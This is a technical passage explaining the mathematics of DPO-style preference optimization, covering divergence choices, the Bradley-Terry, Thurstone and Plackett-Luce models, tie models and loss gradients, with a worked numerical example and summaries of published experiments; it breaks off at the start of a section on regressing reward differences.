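Reverse KL is the only divergence in this family that produces the log-ratio. For the reward to equal β log u plus a shift whatever the rewards are, φ′(u) must equal log u + c for some constant c. Integrating and using φ(1) = 0 gives φ(u) = u log u + (c − 1)(u − 1). The second term adds nothing to the divergence because u = π/π_ref averages to 1 under the reference model, which leaves KL(π‖π_ref). A developer who trains with DPO's log-ratio has therefore chosen reverse KL, even though the training program contains no penalty term.

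Dividing by a normalizer Z(x) is correct for reverse KL, because the exponential turns a shift in the reward into a factor, but it fails for forward KL. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the general optimum as π_ref · (φ′)⁻¹(r/β) divided by Z(x), and Wang and colleagues write the same expression in their main text before replacing it with the additive λ(x). For forward KL, lowering the example's rewards by 2 so that the formula yields positive numbers gives probabilities of 0.310, 0.285 and 0.405, with a penalized total of 0.702, while the true optimum reaches 0.798. Lowering the rewards by 3 instead gives 0.396, 0.309 and 0.295, which makes the best response the least likely, although a constant shift in the rewards should not change the optimum.

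Under reverse KL, β log Z(x) is both the shift in the inversion and the largest total any policy can reach. For other divergences, the two differ. With forward KL, the shift λ is 1.538 and the maximum total is 0.798, and the gap between them changes with the rewards. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) works directly with the maximum as a function of the rewards, because π* may have no closed form. The derivative of this function with respect to a response's reward is that response's probability under π*. In the reverse KL example, raising C's reward by 0.01 raises β log Z(x) by about 0.0065, consistent with C's probability of 0.653.

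### When a response gets probability zero

The chi-squared penalty doesn't satisfy the condition on φ′, since 2(u − 1) is −2 at u = 0 and not minus infinity. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives its optimum as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max( 0, 1 + (r(x, y) − λ(x))/(2β) )

At β = 0.5 all three responses keep some probability. At β = 0.1, λ is 0.770, and the probabilities are 0 for A, 0.184 for B and 0.816 for C. The policy would be the same for any reward of A up to 0.570, so inverting it gives only an upper bound on A's reward. Two rewards that predict quite different preferences between A and B can share an optimal policy, so the reverse of Lemma 2 no longer holds.

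Mixing the KL and chi-squared penalties avoids this. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in what it learned from limited data. They propose a one-line change to DPO that adds the chi-squared divergence, and prove that it is robust to this problem. Wu and colleagues describe this penalty as a mixture of chi-squared and KL. For the mixture φ(u) = u log u + (u − 1)², the reward is β(log u + 2u) plus a shift. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and the linear term means that a large increase in probability requires a very large reward. Response D, which has a reference probability of one in a million, needed a reward of 7.7 to reach a probability of one half under KL, but needs about half a million under the mixture.

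### Experiments with other divergences

Wang and colleagues' training method, f-DPO, fits β φ′(π/π_ref) to comparisons as DPO fits the log-ratio, and λ(x) drops out for the same reason that β log Z(x) does. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons, reverse KL gave the highest accuracy and the least varied text.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of responses |
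|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 |

They interpret this as a trade-off that a developer can adjust by choosing the divergence. Part of the trade-off may come from the penalty's strength, though, because the same β can exert different pressure under different penalties. Close to the reference model, the Jensen-Shannon penalty in their table is half as strong as reverse KL. In the three-response example, it gives C a probability of 0.896 at β = 0.5, close to the 0.906 that reverse KL gives at β = 0.25. Separating the effect of the kind of penalty from that of its strength would require a comparison at matched divergence or matched entropy. The ordering also depended on the judge, since GPT-4 preferred the Jensen-Shannon model to the reverse KL model on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

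## From the Bradley-Terry model to the pairwise loss

Fitting the log-ratio reward to comparisons requires a rule that turns two rewards into the probability that one response is chosen over the other. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the stage-one loss of RLHF. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952.

### Worths and rewards

Bradley came to the problem through taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that flavor has no natural measuring scale and that tasters judge more easily when they have few samples in front of them. The model gives each item i a positive number w_i, its worth, and sets

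P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Multiplying every worth by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to one. RLHF writes the worth of a response as exp(r(x, y)), which turns the formula into the σ of the reward difference:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / ( exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

In the three-response example, the worths are 1, 2 and 4, and the odds that one response is preferred to another are the ratio of their worths.

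The model is restrictive because it requires odds to multiply. Three responses make three pairs, but only two of the pairs' probabilities can vary freely. C's odds against B are 2 and B's odds against A are 2, so C's odds against A must be 4. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace a derivation of the whole model from this multiplication rule to a 1955 paper by Good. They credit the model itself to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in the late 1920s.

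The restriction makes it possible to predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. In one taste test that Bradley analyzes, people made 372 pairwise comparisons among four versions of a product, but never compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted worths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so version 3 should beat version 4 about 62% of the time. A test on the other pairs showed no sign that the model was wrong. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits food and consumer data well, and when it fails, one item often has a feature that the others lack.

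Pooling comparisons from people with different tastes can hide their differences, however. In Bradley and Terry's example, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10. The pooled data showed no significant preference among the diets, although the tasters differed significantly from each other. RLHF and DPO also pool preferences from many annotators, with one reward per response for everybody.

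### Choices between noisy utilities

The formula also follows from a simple picture of how people choose. An annotator perceives each response with a utility U_i = r(x, y_i) + ε_i, where ε_i is random noise, and picks the response with the higher utility. Suppose the two noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Writing r₁ and r₂ for the two rewards, multiply the density of U₁ at u by the probability that U₂ is below u, and integrate:

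P(U₁ > U₂) = ∫ e^(r₁ − u) · exp( −e^(−u) · (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) ) du = e^(r₁) / ( e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) )

The substitution s = e^(−u) reduces the integral to that of a plain exponential. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves the same statement with DPO's implicit rewards in place of r₁ and r₂.

If the noise is normally distributed, the result is the older model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. When its noise is scaled so that B beats A two times in three, C beats A 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% under Bradley-Terry. Bradley and Hamilton's group both report that the two models give similar results in practice, so the exact shape of the noise seems to matter little. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that DPO's reward formula doesn't require Bradley-Terry.

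### Substituting the log-ratio

Write ρ(y) for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The inverted formula for the optimal policy gives r(x, y) = β log ρ(y) + β log Z(x), and taking exponentials gives

exp(r(x, y)) = ρ(y)^β · Z(x)^β

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same prompt yields

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = ρ(y₁)^β Z(x)^β / ( ρ(y₁)^β Z(x)^β + ρ(y₂)^β Z(x)^β )

= ρ(y₁)^β / ( ρ(y₁)^β + ρ(y₂)^β )

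= 1 / ( 1 + (ρ(y₂)/ρ(y₁))^β )

= σ( β log ρ(y₁) − β log ρ(y₂) )

The partition function cancels between the first line and the second because Z(x)^β multiplies every term. The second line is Bradley and Terry's original formula, with ρ(y)^β as the worth of a response. Worths in that formula are defined only up to a common factor, such as Z(x)^β.

For the running example, with β = 0.5 and Z = 4.9, raising the ratio to the power β means taking its square root.

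| Response | π*/π_ref | Worth from the ratio | Worth from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.204 | 0.452 | 1 |
| B | 0.816 | 0.904 | 2 |
| C | 3.265 | 1.807 | 4 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of √4.9, or 2.214, in every row. C beats A with probability 1.807/(1.807 + 0.452) = 0.8, and B beats A with probability 0.904/(0.904 + 0.452) = 2/3, which match the probabilities computed from the rewards. The policy's probabilities alone give odds of 6.4 for C against A, which would wrongly imply a preference of 86%. Dividing those odds by the reference model's odds and raising the result to the power β gives the correct odds of 4.

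### The loss

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The last line of the substitution then becomes the probability that the implicit reward of π_θ assigns to a recorded choice. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a statistical model, looks for the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. That is the same as minimizing the average negative logarithm:

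L_DPO(θ) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log σ( r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Here D is the dataset of triples, and r̂_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward, which replaces the reward network's output in the stage-one loss. Given unlimited comparisons of the right kind and an unrestricted policy class, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is π*. The proof and conditions need a separate section.

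If annotators compare each of the three pairs in the example equally often, the reference model has a loss of 0.693, since it gives every choice a probability of one half. The loss for π* is 0.591, the lowest of any policy. The remaining loss comes from the annotators' inconsistency, because even a perfect model of their choices can't predict which of them will pick A over C.

### The gradient and its weight

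Let u be the gap r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) for one triple. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which equals σ(−u). The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of u is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Together they give

∇L_DPO = −β · E_D[ σ( r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the log-probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. Rafailov and colleagues start training with the policy equal to the reference model, so every implicit reward is initially zero and every pair has weight 1/2, however clear the preference. As the implicit reward of the chosen response rises above that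 of the rejected one, the weight falls to 0.119 at a gap of 2 and to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, the weight is 0.881.

The weights don't have to vanish for training to settle. Take the pair C and A, where 80% of annotators choose C, and let p be the probability of that choice under the current implicit reward. Records with C chosen push toward C with weight 1 − p, and records with A chosen push back with weight p. The net push toward C is

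0.8 · (1 − p) − 0.2 · p = 0.8 − p

This is 0.3 at the start and reaches zero at p = 0.8, where the policy's prediction matches the annotators. If the dataset contains only one comparison of C and A, as is common in practice, there is no opposing preference for that pair. As with unanimous annotators in stage one, the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, and only other pairs or the limits of the network can stop that growth. Ford addressed this problem in 1957, showing that finite estimates require that, however the items are divided into two groups, someone has preferred an item from the second group to one from the first.

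β determines how far the policy must move before the weight becomes small. For the weight to drop to 0.2, the ratio π_θ/π_ref for the chosen response must be 4^(1/β) times the ratio for the rejected one. This factor is 16 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, and about a million at their default of 0.1. If the million-fold change comes entirely from the chosen response, each token must become twice as likely on average in a 20-token response, but only 2.8% more likely in a 500-token one. A long response can therefore gain a large implicit reward from small changes in the probability of each token.

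The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. Without the weight, the update doesn't depend on the reference model, and the corresponding loss has no minimum because the policy can always lower the probability of a rejected response further. Rafailov and colleagues tried something close to this in their unlikelihood baseline, which maximizes log π(y_w|x) and minimizes log π(y_l|x). The resulting model produced long runs of the word "when" when summarizing Reddit posts, which they attribute to the unconstrained minimization of log π(y_l|x). The result shows that this minimization needs some limit, but not that the limit must be exactly the σ from the Bradley-Terry model.

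In the July 2024 version of the DPO preprint, equation 21 in the appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside σ. The error carries through to the appendix's final formula, whose weight is σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)), although the bracket after it has the correct order. That weight would grow as the policy got a pair right. On the pair C and A, the net push toward C would correctly start at 0.3 but then rise toward 0.8 instead of falling to zero. The gradient in the main text is correct, and so is the paper's code, which applies the loss to chosen minus rejected and differentiates it automatically. Lambert gives a full derivation with the correct order throughout.

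### Computing the loss for one pair

The loss for one triple depends on four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The published code first subtracts rejected from chosen within each model, then subtracts the reference model's difference from the policy's. The formula subtracts in a different order but gives the same result. The steps below use π* as the policy, C as the chosen response and A as the rejected one.

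| Quantity | C (chosen) | A (rejected) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π* | −0.426 | −2.282 | 1.856 |
| log π_ref | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.916 |

The two differences are 2.773 apart. Multiplying by β = 0.5 gives 1.386, and σ(1.386) is 0.8, so the loss on this triple is −log 0.8, or 0.223. If the annotator had chosen A instead, the loss would be −log 0.2, or 1.609. The gradient flows only through the policy's two log-probabilities.

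### The hidden unit of reward

The Gumbel noise in the derivation had a fixed size. Let it vary, so that annotators compare r(x, y) + T·ε, where T is a noise temperature: the larger T is, the more erratic their choices. The probability of choosing y₁ becomes

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = σ( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / T )

Comparisons determine only the reward gap divided by T, because doubling all the rewards and T together leaves every choice probability the same. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) accordingly lets the utilities absorb such constants. Setting T = 1, as the Bradley-Terry model does, therefore amounts to choosing a unit for the reward. The Elo system in chess uses a different unit, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a reward gap of log 4 corresponds to about 241 points.

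For a reward model the unit is a matter of convention, but in DPO it affects the policy. The loss fits the implicit reward to r/T, up to a prompt-only shift. Hence

β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y)/T + shift

and dividing by β gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / (βT) )

This is the optimal policy for the true reward with a KL weight of β·T instead of β. Suppose the rewards in the example are in their true units and annotators have T = 2, so they choose C over A only 67% of the time. DPO with β = 0.5 then learns the optimal policy for β = 1, which answers C 42% of the time. With very consistent annotators, at T = 0.2, the same β leads to a policy that answers C 99.9% of the time. A developer who keeps β fixed and switches to more consistent annotators will therefore get a policy further from the reference model. The same happens in two-stage RLHF, because its reward model also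 learns r/T. With either method, developers can compensate for T without measuring it by trying several values of β and keeping the best one, provided T is the same for all prompts.

Labels from a fixed rule correspond to T = 0, where β·T is zero for every β. Rafailov and colleagues used such labels in their sentiment experiment. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 movie-review openings, formed all six pairs, and marked as chosen whichever continuation a sentiment classifier scored as more positive. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, the loss would drive the policy toward always giving the top-scoring continuation, for any β. In real training, limited data, the network and the number of steps keep the policy away from that extreme, so β controls the trade-off between reward and divergence only indirectly.

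T can also differ between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale q, which makes the effective KL weight β·q. Ordinary DPO therefore keeps the policy closest to the reference model on prompts where annotators are most erratic. This may be desirable, but it is a side effect and not a deliberate choice.

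Recovering q requires knowing more than which response won. Khorasani and colleagues use datasets in which annotators also graded how strong each preference was, and convert the grade into a margin m by which the chosen response should lead. Their score for a pair is the reward gap minus m, divided by q. They prove that known scores and margins determine q only if the margins can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one per response. Margins of 1 for B over A, 1 for C over B and 2 for C over A fail this test, because a change in the rewards can offset them. If the margin for C over A were 3, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third would cancel the rewards and leave 1/q.

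Because a prompt with a single pair can never pass the test, and most prompts in their data have only one, they train a small network to predict q from the prompt. They keep q between one half and 2 and don't claim that the network recovers the annotators' true noise. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their best variant won 68% of comparisons with DPO on a panel of 400 prompts and 65% on a panel of 800, as judged by a reward model. That variant also adds the margins and divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, so its advantage can't be attributed to the noise scale alone.

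Papers also differ on whether a larger β means a stronger or weaker KL penalty. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes the optimal policy as π_ref · exp(β r), up to normalization, so a larger β weakens the penalty and the implicit reward is the log-ratio divided by β. But its loss multiplies the log-ratios by β, as Rafailov and colleagues do. A β of 0.1 in its formula for the optimal policy would be 10 in the notation used here, so comparing β across papers requires checking where it appears in the loss.

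## The Plackett-Luce loss for ranked lists

The pairwise loss takes two responses per prompt, but developers often have longer lists, such as four answers ranked by an annotator or eight scored by a program. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings, and the log-ratio reward can be substituted into it just as in the pairwise formula.

### Choosing the best remaining response

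The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response on the list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on to the end. At each stage, the probability of a pick is the response's worth, exp(r), divided by the total worth of the responses still on the list. With the responses numbered from best to worst,

P(y₁ over y₂ over … over y_K | x) = ∏_{k=1}^{K} exp(r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x, y_j))

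The last factor is always 1, because only one response is left. For K = 2 that leaves a single factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. In the running example, A, B and C have worths 1, 2 and 4, and the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | First pick | Second pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 = 0.381 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 | 4/5 | 0.229 |
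| C, A, B | 4/7 | 1/3 | 0.190 |
| A, C, B | 1/7 | 2/3 | 0.095 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 | 1/5 | 0.057 |
| A, B, C | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0.048 |

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the choice rule in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), and the statistician Robin Plackett published his article on rankings, *The Analysis of Permutations*, in 1975. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) credits them with introducing the model independently. Luce started from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. For example, C is twice as likely to be picked as B whether A is on the list (4/7 against 2/7) or not (2/3 against 1/3). The formula follows from this axiom. If A has a worth of 1 and every other response has a worth equal to its odds against A, the probabilities in any list must be proportional to the worths. Dividing each worth by the list's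 total gives probabilities that sum to one.

The axiom is hard to believe when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose the list also contains a light paraphrase of C with the same reward. Under the Plackett-Luce model, B's chance of first place falls from 2/7 to 2/11, and the chance that C or its paraphrase comes first rises from 4/7 to 8/11. An annotator who can hardly tell the two apart would rank B first about as often as before. Such near-copies can easily occur when one model generates several responses to the same prompt.

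If the annotator sorts the whole list by the noisy utilities behind the Bradley-Terry formula, the rankings also follow the Plackett-Luce model. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent statement with random waiting times in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. So in a list of any length, one response ranks above another with exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, because their order depends only on their own two noisy utilities. In the table, the probabilities of the three rankings that put C above A add up to 0.8.

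### The partition function at every stage

Rafailov and colleagues derive the ranking form of their loss in an appendix. As before, write ρ(y) for π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that exp(r(x, y)) = ρ(y)^β · Z(x)^β. Stage k of the ranking becomes

ρ(y_k)^β Z(x)^β / Σ_{j=k}^{K} ρ(y_j)^β Z(x)^β = ρ(y_k)^β / Σ_{j=k}^{K} ρ(y_j)^β

Z(x)^β cancels as it did for a pair, but now once at each of the K stages, provided all the responses answer the same prompt. For the ranking C, B, A the two routes give the same numbers:

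| Responses left | From the rewards | From the log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 4/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.571 | 1.807/(1.807 + 0.904 + 0.452) = 0.571 |
| B, A | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.667 | 0.904/(0.904 + 0.452) = 0.667 |
| A | 1 | 1 |

Both columns multiply to 0.381.

### The loss and its gradient

Replacing π* with the policy in training and taking the negative logarithm gives

L_PL(θ) = −E_D[ Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} log( exp(r̂_θ(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r̂_θ(x, y_j)) ) ]

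where D is now a dataset of prompts with ranked lists. *C2-DPO* (2025) presents this as K − 1 classification problems, each asking which of the remaining responses the annotator picked. The reference model gives all six rankings of A, B and C the same probability, so its loss is log 6, or 1.792. Under π* the loss on the ranking C, B, A is 0.965, and the average over all the rankings that annotators would produce is 1.553, the lowest any policy can reach.

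For the gradient, let p_i(k) be the probability that the current implicit rewards give to picking y_i at stage k. A response gains 1 for the stage at which the annotator picked it and loses p_i(k) for every stage at which it was available:

c_i = 1 − Σ_{k=1}^{i} p_i(k) for i < K, and c_K = −Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} p_K(k)

∇L_PL = −β · E_D[ Σ_{i=1}^{K} c_i · ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) ]

Yamashita and colleagues show that the coefficients always sum to zero. With two responses, c₁ is the DPO weight and c₂ is its negative. With three, training starts with coefficients of 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, so the first step pushes the middle response up slightly. At π*, the ranking C, B, A still has coefficients of 0.429, 0.048 and −0.476, but each response's coefficient averages to zero over the rankings that annotators produce.

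If every annotator ranks a list the same way, this loss has no finite minimum either. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant for unreliable rankings that also removes this problem. Its loss is 1 − δ times the ordinary loss plus δ times the loss on the ranking that the current implicit rewards make least likely. Sorting the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest gives that ranking, so there is no need to search all K! orders. With two responses and δ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.197.

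### One ranking or several pairs

In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had four scored continuations per prompt, enough for a full ranking, but they trained on the six pairs instead. Summing the DPO loss over pairs is equivalent to multiplying the pairs' probabilities, as if someone had judged each pair separately. For the ranking C, B, A, the product is 2/3 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.356, whereas the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.381.

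Pairwise comparisons from one ranking aren't independent. Separate judgments of the three pairs would form a cycle 18% of the time, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. Also, if C beats A, its noise term was probably favorable, which raises its chance of beating B from 2/3 to 5/7. *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation* (2025) explicitly assumes independence and multiplies the probabilities that one accepted item beats each rejected one. For C against A and B, this product is 0.533, while the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.571.

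Splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right rewards when there is plenty of data, because each pair on its own follows Bradley-Terry, but the estimates are slightly less precise. For four responses with equal rewards, standard large-sample formulas show that fitting 1,000 rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss estimates reward gaps about as precisely as fitting 3,833 separately judged pairs. Splitting each ranking into six pairs produces 6,000 pairs, but they give only the precision of 3,600 separately judged ones. Keeping one random pair from each ranking gives the precision of 1,000. Wu, Qian and colleagues point out that a ranking contains more information than any single pair from the same list, and keeping all the pairs preserves most of that advantage.

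Splitting ranked lists into pairs also gives longer lists more relative weight, unless the developer reweights the pairs. A list of four responses contributes 3 terms to the Plackett-Luce loss and a list of eight contributes 7, but after splitting they contribute 6 and 28 pairs.

The pairwise loss is safer in one respect, because Plackett-Luce makes an assumption about how people build a ranking that Bradley-Terry does not. Suppose annotators work from the bottom, repeatedly removing the response they judge worst, with each response's chance of removal proportional to one over its worth. The ranking C, A, B then has probability 0.229 instead of 0.190, but every pair keeps its Bradley-Terry probability. The pairwise loss would still recover the rewards, while the Plackett-Luce loss would slightly overrate A.

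### When annotators record only the best response

If an annotator marks one response as best and leaves the rest unordered, the model adds up the probabilities of every ranking with that response on top. The later stages sum to one, and only the first factor remains:

P(y₁ is best) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / Σ_{j=1}^{K} exp(r(x, y_j))

For C this is 4/7. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, uses this form with log-ratio rewards to compare one good response with several bad ones. The coefficients at the start of training are now 2/3 for C and −1/3 for both A and B. Training pushes B down as hard as A, although the full ranking C, B, A would have pushed B up. Best-of-four choices also carry much less information than full rankings. For four equal responses, 1,000 choices carry as much information as 1,500 separately judged pairs, while 1,000 full rankings carry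 as much as 3,833. With unlimited choices the rewards are still recoverable, because each response comes first with a frequency proportional to its worth.

The same sum over compatible rankings works for any incomplete order. When annotators have ordered only one pair in a list, it reduces to the DPO loss for that pair. For larger incomplete orders, the number of compatible rankings grows quickly, and *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls the direct computation infeasible even for sets of moderate size. Yamashita and colleagues avoid listing the rankings by storing one value for each set of responses that could remain to be ranked. Eight responses have 256 such sets, compared with 40,320 orders. In their coding experiments, the exact loss added less than 0.1% to training time.

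### Training on ranked lists

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, trained two small video-language models with the Plackett-Luce loss. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a detailed caption for each video and then to add one error at a time while keeping the earlier ones, which yields captions in order of accuracy. Human inspection of 100 of these chains found the intended order in 89. They made 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections and compared three losses. DPO used only the top two captions of each chain. A loss from *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) set the top caption against all the others, and Plackett-Luce used the whole order. Claude then scored the models' captions from 1 to 10 on PE-Video, one of the two collections:

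| Loss | PerceptionLM-1B, relevance | PerceptionLM-1B, descriptiveness | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, relevance | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, top two captions | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 7.25 |
| Top caption against the rest | 7.57 | 7.59 | 7.35 | 7.27 |
| Plackett-Luce | 7.67 | 7.72 | 7.46 | 7.40 |

The gains are consistent but small. Human judges preferred the Plackett-Luce version of PerceptionLM to the DPO version on 56 of 100 videos. If they had no preference, a result at least this favorable would occur by chance about one time in seven. On VDC, a captioning benchmark, the three versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored almost the same. Training also included a term that rewards predicting the correct caption token by token, because the models' ability to generate text collapsed without it.

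Blume and colleagues did not train DPO on all the pairs in a chain, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking loss from that of using more captions. They also tested RankNet, an older pairwise loss that they describe as DPO without a reference model. With a different judge, it scored 4.91 for relevance against 5.27 for Plackett-Luce. They take this as evidence that the KL constraint helps, but RankNet also works pair by pair, so the test changed two things at once.

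Yamashita and colleagues compare a joint loss with a DPO baseline that treats each ordered pair separately. In their coding experiments, the current policy writes eight programs per problem during training. One program ranks above another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. The joint loss is the negative logarithm of the total Plackett-Luce probability of all rankings that respect this order. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they averaged three training runs per method. The joint loss raised the share of problems solved completely from 39.7% to 44.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and from 66.3% to 67.9% for a 4-billion-parameter one. On two tests of instruction following, the joint loss scored 61.3% against the baseline's 61.0%, and 90.1% against 89.0%.

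These differences are modest, as expected given that splitting loses little precision, except for the five-point gap for the smallest model. That gap is harder to explain by precision alone, and the pairwise runs for that model varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

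## Where the partition function cancels and where it must be estimated

The pairwise and ranking losses lose Z(x) for the same reason, and that reason covers many other losses. Z(x) cancels in any loss that depends on the rewards only through differences between responses to the same prompt, as long as those responses share one β and one reference model. With ρ(y) standing for π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as before, the proof takes two lines:

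r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ( β log ρ(y₁) + β log Z(x) ) − ( β log ρ(y₂) + β log Z(x) )

= β log ρ(y₁) − β log ρ(y₂)

If a loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, a program can compute it from log-ratios alone. Conversely, if adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes a loss, the loss depends only on reward differences, because we can subtract the first response's reward from every reward without changing the loss. So for a loss on a single prompt, leaving out Z(x) is safe exactly when adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss.

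The β log Z terms cancel only if both responses in a pair are scored with the same β and the same reference model. In the three-response example, β log Z is 0.795 at β = 0.5 and 0.642 at β = 1, so scoring C with β = 0.5 and A with β = 1 gives a gap of 1.234 instead of the true 1.386. If both responses are scored with β = 0.5 but one uses a uniform reference model, β log Z for that response is 0.973, and the gap is off by 0.178. Different pairs can use different values of β, because the terms cancel within each pair.

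### Thurstone's model and ties

Thurstone's model, in which the noise on each perceived utility is normal, passes the test at once:

P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = Φ( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / s )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. The model depends only on the difference in rewards, so the loss −log Φ((r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))/s) needs no partition function. With s = 1.609, the implicit rewards of 0.592 for C and −0.795 for A give C an 80.6% chance of winning, as do the rewards themselves.

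The partition function cancels in both the DPO and Thurstone losses, but they train differently. Each pair starts with a weight of 0.5 under DPO and 0.496 under the Thurstone loss. If the rejected response leads by 5, the weights are 0.993 and 2.10. DPO's weight can never exceed 1, while the Thurstone weight keeps growing with the gap. A wrongly labeled pair would therefore affect the policy much more under the Thurstone loss, which assumes normal noise.

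Bradley-Terry has no place for an annotator who finds two responses equally good. Rao and Kupper filled the gap in 1967 with a threshold: the annotator declares a winner only if the perceived lead exceeds some amount α. Davidson's model of 1970 instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In terms of the worths w₁ and w₂, the probabilities that y₁ wins are

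Rao-Kupper: w₁ / ( w₁ + ν w₂ ), with ν = e^α

Davidson: w₁ / ( w₁ + w₂ + 2ν √(w₁w₂) )

The two models scale ν differently. Each worth carries a factor Z(x)^β, and so does the geometric mean √(w₁w₂), so the factor drops out of both formulas. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* sets ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, which makes equally good responses tie half the time. For C against A the models then give these probabilities, whether one starts from the worths 4 and 1 or from the ratio-based worths 1.807 and 0.452:

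| Outcome | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| C wins | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.444 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.352 | 0.444 |
| A wins | 0.200 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

For a pair marked as a tie, the loss is the negative logarithm of the tie probability, and its gradient pushes the implicit reward gap toward zero. The paper tested this on two translation tasks and on summarization. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one response labeled the winner, lowered quality at nearly every level of KL divergence and kept the policies closer to the reference model. Training on the same pairs with either of the two tie losses avoided that drop in quality. In translation, the tied pairs were the two outputs with the closest automatic scores, and in summarization they were the pairs with the smallest gap under a DPO-trained model, so none were ties that annotators had declared.

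### Regressing reward differences

Sometimes the developer has numerical scores from a reward model or a program, and turning them into winners and losers throws information away. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the log-ratios to the scores by least squares. The obvious loss would compare r(x, y) with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and it contains the partition function. They take two responses to the same prompt and regress the difference:

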